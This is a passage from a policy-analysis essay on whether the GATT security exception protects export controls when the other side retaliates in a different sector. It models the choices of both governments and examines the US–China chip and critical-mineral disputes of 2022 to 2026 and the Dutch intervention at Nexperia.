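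A complainant has to identify the specific measure it objects to. It can challenge an unwritten measure, but it must prove that the measure exists, what it requires and that the government is responsible for it. The companies with the best evidence usually still hope to sell in the country concerned and do not want to testify against its government. Each incident also has an innocent explanation, such as pests in a fruit shipment or a backlog at a licensing office.

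Even the European Union could not get a ruling this way. In late 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name, Lithuanian exporters could no longer clear goods through Chinese customs. The EU complained to the WTO in January 2022, suspended the case two years later and let it lapse.

Investigations are public, but it can be hard to tell what would end them. In July 2025 President Trump announced a higher tariff on Brazil in a statement that began with the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, the country's former president. Within a week USTR opened an investigation of Brazil's trade practices. Vidigal and Coelho list electronic payments, ethanol duties, intellectual property and illegal deforestation among its subjects. With so many grievances raised, Brazil could not know which concession would satisfy the United States, and a complaint about any one of them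 would have left the rest in place.

New export controls are also public, but their motive can be just as uncertain. On 4 April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* treats this as a response to American technology controls and describes China's emerging system as a "mirror image" of the American one, with its own limits on end uses and rules that apply to foreign companies. But the United States had announced worldwide tariffs two days earlier, which would explain the timing at least as well. A government that wanted the licensing requirement lifted could not be sure whether to relax its chip controls or its tariffs.

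### The other side's security exception

A country that retaliates with export controls can defend them under the same clause as the government it is retaliating against. China learned the value of this defence after losing a case in which it had used a different one.

In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export duties and quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China argued that the quotas conserved exhaustible natural resources, one of the aims listed in Article XX. That defence requires a government to restrict its own producers or consumers even-handedly as well. The panel found in March 2014 that the quotas served industrial policy more than conservation, because they limited what foreigners could buy while keeping supplies available to manufacturers in China. China defended the duties as protecting health from mining pollution. The panel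 rejected that defence because it held that the general exceptions did not apply to China's promise, made when it joined the WTO, to give up most export duties. The Appellate Body upheld the main findings in August, and China removed the quotas and duties in 2015.

China has presented its recent controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths as measures to protect national security and prevent the spread of weapons. Unlike with a conservation defence, it would not need to limit its own factories' use of the minerals, since Article XXI contains no such condition. Nor would it need to treat all foreign buyers alike, because security measures normally distinguish between friends and rivals. Refusing American buyers while supplying Japanese ones would be hard to justify as conservation.

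Some of China's controls would fit the military-supply limb of Article XXI fairly well. Triolo writes that all American missile guidance systems contain rare earth magnets, and thinks China is unlikely ever to license exports for military use in the United States. Refusing to sell magnets to a missile manufacturer restricts trade that is literally "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". Sales to a maker of electric cars do not have that purpose, so China would have the same difficulty justifying a refusal under this limb as the United States has with chips for civilian companies.

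A control that China introduced only to win tariff concessions could also fail the 2019 panel's good-faith test. To support this argument, a complainant could cite Article 48 of China's 2020 Export Control Law, which allows "reciprocal measures" against countries that abuse export controls to harm China's security and interests. But China could cite the same article to reply that being cut off from advanced chips is itself a threat to its security. If a panel had accepted the American argument that chips should be restricted because computing power has military value, it would find that reply hard to dismiss.

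### What a valid exception stops

If a panel upheld the American chip controls and its ruling became final, China could not obtain permission to retaliate for a breach of the rules. This is the protection a valid exception reliably gives, although a non-violation complaint offers a narrow and largely untested way around it. China would also have no right to rebalance, but on the panels' reasoning in the steel cases, it would have none even if the exception failed.

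The ruling would not affect China's mineral licences, customs inspections or purchasing decisions, which the United States would have to challenge in separate cases.

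## The argument that an exception protects little when retaliation can cross sectors

If the United States can lawfully restrict chips and still lose its supply of gallium, it is fair to ask how much the exception has gained it. A sceptic could argue that it has gained very little, in five steps:

1. An exception removes only a government's liability under the agreement that contains it.
2. The other side can impose costs elsewhere, in sectors that have nothing to do with the dispute.
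3. It will do so when it expects to gain more than the retaliation costs it, including any penalty for breaking the rules.
4. The costs it imposes can exceed the value of the original measure.
5. So a government may drop a lawful measure, or never adopt it.

The argument shows that lawful measures can fail, but exceptions still have some use. A government without one would face the same retaliation and possibly authorised retaliation as well. How often lawful measures fail depends on quantities that a simple model helps to separate.

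### Two governments, two decisions

Call the government that relies on the exception A and its trading partner B. A's measure is worth S to A, after subtracting what the measure costs A's own companies. A thinks that B will retaliate with probability q, and that the retaliation would cost A an amount L. If A simply compares the two, it keeps the measure when

S > qL.

B gains G if A gives in, which B thinks will happen with probability p. Retaliating costs B an amount c, mostly in lost trade, and B also pays a penalty K if its retaliation breaks the rules. B retaliates when

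pG > c + K.

Suppose, using invented figures, that S is $20 billion, q is 0.8 and L is $30 billion. A's expected loss is $24 billion, so A gives up a measure worth $20 billion. If A has stockpiled the materials that B might withhold, cutting L to $15 billion, the expected loss falls to $12 billion and A keeps the measure. A would keep it even if retaliation were certain, because the $15 billion loss would still be less than the $20 billion the measure is worth.

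If p is 0.6 and G is 25 for B, its expected gain is 15. When c is 5 and K is 4, retaliation costs B 9 and is worth it. If K rises to 12, the cost is 17 and B holds back. B is indifferent when K is 10.

The exception changes these sums in only two ways. It removes the part of L that would come from authorised retaliation, and it may raise K, because B has no breach to complain of and its response is harder to excuse. But K is small while B can appeal any ruling to a tribunal with no members. Under the American reading of Article XXI, K would fall towards zero, because B's retaliation would be no more open to review than A's measure.

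The model is too simple in at least two ways. It treats p as fixed, but B can often see A's stockpiles and will realise that A is less likely to give in. If p falls to 0.3, B's expected gain is 7.5, which is less than 9, so B does not retaliate even with K at its original 4. Stockpiles can therefore deter retaliation as well as reduce A's losses. The model also counts all of L, when A should count only the losses it could avoid by giving in. If B would keep its mineral controls anyway, A gains nothing by dropping its chip controls.

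### Whether legality matters outside the agreement

Almost by definition, an exception removes liability only under its own agreement, since Article XXI opens with the words "Nothing in this Agreement". One objection to the argument is that a legal finding can influence allies, courts and companies that it does not bind.

This seems most plausible for allies. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that when the key points of an economic network lie in several countries, those countries have to act together to use it for coercion. Advanced chip production depends on several countries, including the Netherlands, which supplies some of the machines. If a ruling made it easier for the Dutch government to justify at home a decision to join the American controls, China would have fewer alternative suppliers and S would rise.

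But the United States has often managed without its allies' approval. When it reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, some of which may have had no presence in America. France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". According to Farrell and Newman, the sanctions still had serious effects, largely because of America's importance to the global financial network.

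Companies, too, seem to care more about market access than legality. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, point out that foreign banks comply with American secondary sanctions, which penalise outsiders for dealing with a sanctioned country, even when those dealings are legal where the bank operates. They comply because their American business is worth more to them. A WTO panel ruling is unlikely to change that, since the business they give up is already lawful. Domestic courts could make more of a difference, but American courts do not let WTO rulings override American statutes.

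The premise that an exception only removes liability would be weakened if a ruling changed what allies or companies did while everything else stayed the same, for example if several hesitant allies adopted a technology control after a panel upheld it. No panel has ruled on such a control, so the evidence for AI is indirect.

### Chokepoints and joint threats

Almost any country can impose some costs in another sector. For example, China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China answered a series of American restrictions with measures that included tighter export controls on drones and a security review of imported printers and copiers. The argument holds only if those costs are large, and most trade does not give a government that much leverage.

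Farrell and Newman argue that economic networks tend to become centralised, because each new user benefits from joining the hub that everyone else already uses. Their main example is SWIFT, a messaging service based near Brussels that banks use to arrange international payments. It grew from about 500 users in 1977 to some 11,000 by 2016. A government can cut others off from such a hub if it has authority over the hub and the laws and agencies needed to give the order. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect. In their 2019 account, the United States had authority over the main internet companies and could use them to collect information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off other countries.

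China's position in minerals only partly fits this theory. Farrell and Newman exclude commodity markets that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Rare earth refining has very few suppliers, so the exclusion does not clearly apply. But a refinery is not a network hub either, because a magnet maker gains little when other magnet makers use the same one. China's leverage is closer to bilateral dependence, which Farrell and Newman treat separately. In bilateral dependence, a country needs a good from another and has no substitute supplier. Such leverage is probably less durable than control of a network, because a single new refinery is useful to its first customer, while banks can leave SWIFT only if many of them move together.

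Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, uses a broader definition of a chokepoint, which clearly covers minerals. A country or group of close allies must have a dominant share of the market, buyers must have no short-term substitutes, and the controlling side must be able to hurt its target badly without hurting itself much. By Fishman's figures, China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths and Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips.

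Many apparent chokepoints fail one of these tests. The United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China when the pandemic began, and suffered serious shortages when China curbed exports. But American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. American tariffs fail the market-share test because the United States buys only about 13% of the world's imports. Brazil and China both sold much less to the United States in 2025 and still set records for total exports. Rare earths are harder to replace because a typical mining project takes nine years to start producing. Still, the US Treasury secretary has suggested that the United States could break China's hold on the supply chain in two years.

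A country can also gain leverage because of the measure it is retaliating against. China had most of the refineries long before it had a comprehensive system for licensing their output. If Triolo is right that the American controls prompted that system, L resulted partly from A's own policy, and an estimate of L made in October 2022 would have been too low.

Clayton and colleagues offer a reason for governments to retaliate across sectors rather than within one. In their model, a company buys from two suppliers and could take the goods without paying. If cheating one supplier would make both cut it off, the company has much more to lose than if only the cheated supplier did, so both can safely sell it more. A powerful country, which they call a hegemon, can coordinate these threats. The company benefits from the extra trade, and the hegemon uses that benefit to demand something in return,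 such as dropping a rival's technology. It can raise its demands only until the company would rather refuse. Clayton and colleagues prove that the hegemon never does worse by combining every threat it can.

This suggests that a government with leverage over minerals, cars and farm goods should threaten to use it in all three sectors at once. But the main version of the model has only one hegemon, and its targets are companies too small to affect the world economy. It therefore describes American pressure on European buyers of Huawei equipment better than relations between the United States and China, each of which can threaten the other. Clayton and colleagues model competition between hegemons in an extension.

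The premise about leverage is fairly easy to test, at least in principle. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates how vulnerable each country would be if trade with another stopped, then checks whether countries that imposed sanctions in the past were the more powerful ones by that measure. A similar estimate for particular minerals would have to allow for stockpiles and substitutes. If buyers replaced the lost supply within a few months, the premise would fail for that mineral, even if China had a large share of the market.

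### What retaliation costs the retaliator

An obvious objection to the third premise is that retaliation hurts the country that retaliates. American tariffs on Canada are a good example. Fishman cites an estimate that a 25% tariff would cost American households about $700 each. The United States ended up exempting the vast majority of Canadian goods, even though Canada sends it more than 75% of its exports and cannot quickly redirect them. By December 2025 the effective US tariff on Canada was 3.1%, the lowest among major US trading partners.

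Rare earths are much cheaper to withhold. Fishman writes that China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. He compares this with an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that a 30% loss of the US supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cut American GDP by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. In the model, L could be well over a hundred times c.

That ratio probably exaggerates China's advantage, because export revenue is only part of c. Customers who find another supplier may never come back, and the United States could retaliate in turn. Fishman himself warns that each use of a chokepoint, whether American chips or Chinese minerals, gives other countries a reason to escape from it.

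Fear of counter-retaliation can stop a country from retaliating even when it has permission. Chisik and Onder (2017), in *Does Limited Punishment Limit the Scope for Cross-Retaliation?*, give the example of a dispute over the Byrd Amendment, an American law that passed anti-dumping duties on to the companies that had asked for them. Eight WTO members were authorised to retaliate in 2004. The European Community, Canada, Japan and Mexico did so. Brazil, Chile and India were among those that did not, and Chisik and Onder think they wanted to avoid retribution. Since the retaliation was lawful, K was zero, so the deterrent must have been c. For this reason, the third premise may often be false for smaller countries, even with very weak rules.

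The model could also understate how often retaliation would occur, because it assumes that B gains only if A gives in. Fishman distinguishes coercion from measures meant only to weaken an adversary, and puts the American chip controls in the second group. Mineral controls could also serve to weaken an adversary, since they deprive foreign arms makers of magnets, and they may leave China's own manufacturers with cheaper supplies. If such benefits are worth 3 to B whatever A does, then with K at 12, B gains 18 in total and loses 17, so the penalty that deterred it before no longer does.

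A threat China made in November 2026 offers a small test of the premise. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as promising countermeasures if the United States went ahead with its new rule on rented computing. The rule took effect two days later. A response in a sector where China had little to lose would fit the premise. If China instead chose a sector where it lost more than it could expect to gain, pride or domestic politics would explain the choice better than the inequality. One case would prove little either way, and a proper test would need many threats, including those that were not carried out.

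### How much security is worth

Most trade measures look too expensive to keep when compared with a possible loss of $600 billion, but nobody knows what S is. Triolo writes that the US government did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls and that their supporters cannot say convincingly what the controls have gained. A New York Fed study, which Triolo cites, found that the controls impose significant costs on the American companies that make the restricted technology. Those costs reduce S even before anyone retaliates.

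Supporters of the controls would reply that governments routinely accept large costs for security. The editor's introduction to Triolo's essay describes them as thinking it prudent to limit China's access even at "clear and mounting economic costs". Some of them believe that the first country to build superintelligent AI will gain a decisive military advantage. Someone who thinks this likely should be willing to pay almost anything to be first, so S would exceed qL for any realistic L. Triolo considers this advantage theoretical, but even a modest chance of losing a future war can justify a very large expense.

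The US government has not acted as though S were unlimited. Triolo notes that it changed its licensing requirements in ways that allowed some advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's H20, to go to China. This is partly because American officials disagree about S. Fishman describes one camp in the Trump administration that wants tighter controls to slow China's progress and another that wants looser ones to keep China dependent on American chips. For the second camp S may be negative, in which case it would want looser controls even if China made no threat to retaliate.

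Governments may also refuse to give in because they dislike being coerced. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a rival that threatens to cause a trade crisis, and gives the defending country a political advantage that depends on the strength of the norm against yielding. In the worked example, A faced an expected loss of 24 to protect a measure worth 20. If its leaders would also lose the equivalent of 5 in reputation or votes by giving in, A would hold out. Public threats may therefore be less effective than quiet ones, because leaders can give in to a quiet threat without appearing weak.

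A fair test of the premise needs an estimate of S made before A holds out or yields. If S is inferred afterwards from A's choice, with holding out taken as proof of a high S and yielding as proof of a low one, no outcome could count against the premise. If a government published what it expected a control to achieve and what it was willing to lose for it, outsiders could later compare those figures with the damage and with what the government did.

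### How linked sectors can support cooperation

Cross-sector retaliation is a danger to a government that uses an exception, but the threat of it can also help hold an agreement together and discourage governments from misusing its exceptions.

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied firms that compete in several markets at once and found conditions under which this helps them collude. The same logic applies to governments. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government could gain 10 by breaking its promises on farm trade but would lose 14 in future farm trade. In chips it could gain 10 and would lose only 8. If its partner responds sector by sector, the government keeps its farm promises and breaks its chip promises. If its partner would end cooperation in both sectors after a breach in either, breaking both sets of promises would bring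 a gain of 20 and a loss of 22, so the government keeps both. The spare deterrence in farm goods makes up for the shortage in chips. Linking the sectors would not help if they were identical, because both would then have enough deterrence or both would have too little.

Governments may have little spare deterrence in practice. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) studies agreements that link tariffs to environmental policy. If the two policies are independent, using trade threats to enforce environmental promises leaves less deterrence for the trade promises, and tariffs rise. Linkage strengthens both only when a government would gain less from breaking both promises together than the sum of what it would gain from breaking each alone. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* reaches a similar result and adds that linkage can weaken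 cooperation when the government would gain more than that sum. Chips and chipmaking machines may be such a case. Restricting chips achieves more if the rival cannot make its own, so a government gains more from restricting both than from the two restrictions separately. Restrictions on chips and soybeans look much more independent.

WTO rules also cap retaliation at the harm done. *Limiting Cross-Retaliation when Punishment is Limited* (Chisik and Onder, 2010) uses an example to show why such a cap can make cross-retaliation counterproductive. Two governments trade in two sectors, and each earns 10 per period in each sector while both cooperate. A government that commits a moderate breach in one sector earns 16 there. If its partner responds with an equal breach in the same sector, each government earns 4 there from then on, or 14 per period across both sectors. If the partner responds in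 the other sector instead, the offender still earns 16 in the first sector and earns 1 in the second, for a total of 17.

The cross-sector punishment is therefore milder, and more governments will risk a breach. Cooperation survives same-sector punishment if governments value next period's earnings at least half as much as this period's. Under cross-sector punishment, they must value them at least two-thirds as much. After a breach, however, both governments would prefer the cross-sector response, because each then earns 17 instead of 14. Chisik and Onder conclude that governments have to agree on the limits on cross-retaliation in advance. Their later paper derives the result for tariffs in a fuller model, which assumes that tariffs interact within sectors but not across them. Nobody has shown that the result holds for export controls.

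Retaliation outside the rules has no cap. In the 2010 example, if any breach ended all cooperation in both sectors, the threat would deter slightly more than capped retaliation, because governments would cooperate even if they gave the future slightly less than half the weight of the present. But if deterrence failed, both governments would earn nothing. Under a cap, a government that cared too little about the future to cooperate fully might still limit itself to a moderate breach in one sector.

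This research weakens the sceptic's argument in one respect. Some measures ought to fail, because governments sometimes claim security reasons for protecting an industry. In the earlier example, where A's expected loss is 12, A would drop a measure worth 5 but keep one worth 20. Cross-sector retaliation could therefore filter out pretexts without a tribunal having to judge motives. Maruyama and Wolff's proposal to replace review with a right to withdraw concessions rests on a similar idea.

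The filter depends on power, though. A small country may have to abandon a genuine security measure worth 20 to avoid a loss of 30, while a large country that nobody dares to punish can keep a pretext worth 5. A tribunal that could enforce its rulings would at least apply the same test to both.

### Measures that never appear

The argument's conclusion is harder to test than its premises because the clearest cases leave few traces. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a well-designed threat makes the target comply, so nobody has to carry it out. Public records of retaliation therefore overrepresent failed threats and may make governments look more willing to resist than they are.

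A measure can also survive in a weaker form. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) reports the political scientist David Baldwin's view that economic pressure should be judged against what would have happened without it, since full compliance almost never occurs. By that standard, the sceptic has partial evidence when a government delays a control for a year or limits it to fewer companies.

Triolo describes a possible case from February 2026, when the US Defense Department withdrew an updated list of Chinese "military companies" after pressure from the White House. The reason may have been fear of Chinese retaliation, a wish for better relations, or disagreement about which companies belonged on the list. If the withdrawal was a concession, it lasted about four months. Kok (2026) reports in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* that the Pentagon had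 gone ahead with a blacklist by June and that China responded with export controls on ten American companies.

Internal government documents would settle such cases better than any model. To support the argument, they would have to show that officials judged a measure lawful and worthwhile but dropped it because another country might retaliate in a different sector. Without such records, researchers could compare governments that have similar security concerns but depend on Chinese minerals to different degrees. If the more dependent governments adopted just as many controls just as quickly, that would cast serious doubt on the conclusion that an exception protects little, even if each of the argument's premises were sometimes true.

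## What happened when exceptions met retaliation, 2022 to 2026

Three disputes roughly test the sceptic's argument. The United States restricted AI chips, and China withheld minerals. The Netherlands took powers over a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China blocked the company's exports. The European Union regulated digital platforms and AI, and the United States threatened tariffs. No trade tribunal ruled on any of these disputes, so bargaining and domestic politics largely decided which measures survived.

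### Chips and gallium, 2022 to 2024

China was slow to retaliate against the American chip controls of October 2022. It complained to the WTO that December, but restricted no minerals until the following summer, when it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. In October 2023, three days after the United States widened its chip controls, China announced that exports of some kinds of graphite, which battery makers need, would also require licences. Licensing let Chinese officials see who was buying what and stop particular shipments later.

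In December 2024 the United States restricted more chipmaking equipment and added about 140 names to its Entity List. The next day China issued Announcement No. 46, which bans exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the announcement also in principle bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and requires stricter checks on buyers of graphite.

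The military clause closely fits the military-supply exception in Article XXI. The minerals clause does not, because it also stops sales to makers of phone chargers and fibre-optic cable. When China later made concessions, it suspended the minerals clause and kept the military one.

China accounts for 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The likely damage from losing Chinese supplies is much less certain. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would lower American GDP by about $3.4 billion. Fishman quotes another estimate by Survey researchers that losing 30% of the neodymium supply would cost more than $600 billion.

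Much of the more than hundredfold gap probably comes from assumptions about how quickly buyers find substitutes and whether a factory that lacks one cheap input loses all its output. The minerals also differ, but that hardly explains a gap this large. A government estimating the cost of retaliation in advance would face the same uncertainty.

Many American buyers also got antimony oxide despite the ban, though they paid more for it. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported more antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico in the five months after the ban than in almost three years before it.

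After the ban, the United States tightened its chip controls again in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. If China meant the ban to make the United States relax the controls, it had not worked by then, though China may also have meant it as a warning about what it could do next.

### Rare earths in the spring of 2025

The licences China introduced in April 2025 for seven rare earths had a faster effect. Carmakers ran short of magnets for small electric motors, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up its licences, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July.

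Later in July the United States said it would let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within earlier limits. The government had stopped those sales in April, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China* describes the relaxation as part of a trade agreement with China.

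The software restrictions are poor evidence for the sceptic, because they were mostly a bargaining chip. Washington imposed them when magnets were scarce and dropped them once China promised to release more. The H20 decision is better evidence, because that restriction had a stated security purpose and the government gave it up within three months, although the danger it had cited remained. But the officials who favoured looser controls wanted to sell the H20 anyway, and the mineral shortage may only have helped them win the internal argument.

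China's behaviour makes the H20 even harder to see as a concession. Within weeks of the reversal, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip, which they probably would not have done if China had used its minerals as leverage mainly to obtain H20s.

### The affiliates rule and the truce

On 30 September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security published the affiliates rule, which lasted only about six weeks. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often buy American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. The Bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) describes the rule, under which any company at least 50% owned by listed entities automatically faced the same restrictions as its owners.

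On 9 October China greatly widened its rare earth controls, extending them to some products made abroad with Chinese materials. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China also added controls on certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On 30 October he met President Xi in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed on a truce.

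The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives the American account of the terms. China would suspend its October controls and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It would also lift retaliatory tariffs on American farm goods, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. The United States would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspend the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. Both sides would suspend their measures against each other's shipping.

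The White House overstated the effect of the general licences when it described them as the "de facto removal" of every Chinese mineral control since 2023. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research institute, told Voice of America that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on military sales both remained. China had therefore kept the rules it would need to stop exports again.

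The United States also kept its means of restricting exports. The bargain left out the October 2022 chip controls, the limits on chipmaking equipment and the Entity List, and the notice suspending the affiliates rule provided for the rule to return automatically a year later. The Bureau expected the suspension to reduce licence applications by only 245 in that year. That figure probably understates the rule's importance, since many suppliers would have refused the sale rather than apply.

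The affiliates rule is the sceptic's best example among the things Washington gave up. Nobody had won a case against it. The government had adopted it to stop a known method of evasion, and a year without it gave listed companies time to buy and stockpile through their subsidiaries. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in 2025. It is impossible to work out what the rule alone was traded for, because the same deal also covered soybeans, tariffs, port fees and chemicals used to make fentanyl.

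### Licences in return for revenue

While bargaining over export controls, the United States also began to charge for exemptions from them. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H20, in return for export licences. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The Commerce Department issued rules for such sales in January 2026, with conditions on volume, testing and the buyer's security procedures.

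These payments would be awkward for the United States if a WTO panel applied the 2019 test of good faith. If H200s in Chinese data centres threaten America's essential security, collecting a quarter of the sale price does not reduce the threat. China would argue that the government was selling permission to export and that its real concern was commercial.

The United States could reasonably defend restrictions on its newest chips. A government can consider an older chip safe enough to sell but not a newer one, and the December decision excluded Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. The United States could also argue that Chinese reliance on American chips is good for American security. So the payments most weaken the case for restricting chips no better than those already on sale, and any claim that officials refuse licences on security grounds alone.

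The charge also raises legal problems. GATT Article XI exempts export taxes, but Article I would still require the same tax on chips for Japan as on chips for China. If the charge is instead a licensing fee, Article VIII limits it to roughly the cost of the service, and a quarter of the price of an H200 is more than it could cost to process an application.

The US constitution forbids taxes on exports. To get around this, the administration imposed a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips, which applies to H200s made in Taiwan when they pass through the United States on their way to China. Washington has promised WTO members duty-free treatment for chips, so to defend the tariff it would have to invoke the security exception again, this time for a measure that raises money from the sales it permits.

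The effect on allies may matter more than the effect on a panel that may never meet. *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns of a perception that national security "can be traded away for commercial gain". CNAS also ran a war game in which teams played foreign governments in future trade conflicts. Emily Kilcrease, who directs its economic security programme, said teams "froze" their plans to depend less on China once the United States gave that aim a lower priority. She added that Japan and the Netherlands, which the United States had pressed to restrict chipmaking equipment, would have to ask how durable the American position was.

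A war game is weak evidence of what real cabinets will do, but the reasoning is plausible. A Dutch minister who gives up export sales to support an American export control takes a political risk, and that risk looks much worse if the United States may later lift the control in exchange for soybean purchases.

### Tighter controls during the truce

The truce did not stop the United States from adopting new restrictions. In May 2026, the month of Trump's state visit to Beijing, Washington moved to close a loophole covering the overseas units of Chinese companies, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). China answered the Pentagon's blacklist in June and a group of American restrictions in August. In July, however, it condemned a new round of American tariffs without retaliating, according to *China condemns US over new Section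 301 tariffs* (Xu, 2026).

Trump and Xi agreed in September to extend the truce by two months while they negotiated tariff cuts. On 9 November both governments extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists the suspended Chinese measures, including an extra 24% tariff on American goods, special port fees and restrictions on companies on two blacklists. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the affiliates rule suspended until the same date.

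A week later the Bureau issued its remote-access rule, aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to the Straits Times, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Its foreign ministry complained that the rule ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). When the rule took effect on 19 November, China could have retaliated simply by letting its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire on 27 November. On 24 November it instead extended the pause to 27 January 2027.

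This episode is the strongest evidence from the four years against the view that cross-sector retaliation makes security measures worthless. Washington tightened its controls during a truce, in an area where China had much to lose. China held back, even though it had just threatened to respond and controlled nearly the whole supply of a mineral that chipmakers need.

Several explanations fit these facts. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told the Straits Times that Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. But the Treasury helped write the rule, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, was also one of the main negotiators of the truce, which makes Zhou's explanation less convincing than it would be if a single office had acted alone.

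Domestic politics may have mattered more. Xi faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and has reason to want calm relations until then. Beijing may also have wanted to see how strictly the United States would enforce the rule. Trump had publicly supported Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official quoted in the same article, thought the return reassured China that Trump still believed in selling it technology. According to the article, however, China had probably planned the extension before Huang came back.

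Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai said that China had kept a "re-escalation switch". The two-month extension fits this view, because China gives up little by pausing the ban for so short a time and can threaten it again in January. The truce ends on 10 January and the minerals pause on 27 January, so China will also have more than two weeks to see what the United States does, although it may have set the later date simply by adding two months to the old deadline.

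The truce seems to have influenced which controls Washington chose. In November 2026 the United States could have let the affiliates rule return without any new drafting. Instead it extended the rule's suspension and wrote a different restriction on rented computing, which the truce had not clearly covered. China accused it of breaking the leaders' understandings but could not point to a published promise about rented computing. If this was deliberate, the threat of retaliation protected the specific terms of the truce and left the United States free to tighten controls elsewhere.

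Almost at once, on 25 November, the United States proposed new tariffs over manufacturing overcapacity, including a 20% rate for China. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as reserving the right to respond, while noting that Washington had exempted goods covered by the planned tariff cuts. Four days later, Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) reports, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that the United States would tighten chip controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Hassett would probably have been more careful if he had expected China to respond by cutting off gallium.

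### Nexperia and the carmakers

The Dutch government had far less bargaining power. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, so the affiliates rule of September 2025 would have restricted Nexperia too. Dutch officials had been trying to get Nexperia an exemption.

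On 30 September 2025, the day the affiliates rule was published, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply. The government accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving technology, money and production assets to a foreign entity. In a separate case brought by members of Nexperia's board, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

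China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes many of its chips in Europe but sends them to Dongguan, in Guangdong province, for packaging and testing. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs* puts the Dongguan plant's share at half of the company's global volume, while the head of Nexperia's Chinese unit puts it at about 70% of shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

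Within weeks, carmakers on several continents were warning that they would run out of chips. AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) reports that Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico that makes its HR-V. In November, Honda told investors that the shortage would reduce its annual profit by about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. It faced this loss even though it had no part in the dispute and the chips it lacked cost very little each.

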